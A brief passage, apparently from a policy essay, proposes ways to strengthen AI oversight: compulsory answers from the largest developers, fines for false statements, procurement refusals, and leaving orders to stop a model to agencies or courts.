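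Congress could strengthen the proposal by requiring the largest developers to answer and fining them for false statements. Government agencies could also refuse to buy from companies that don't answer, as Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest. The private body could still judge the answers without fear of the president, but an order to stop a model would have to come from an agency or a court.
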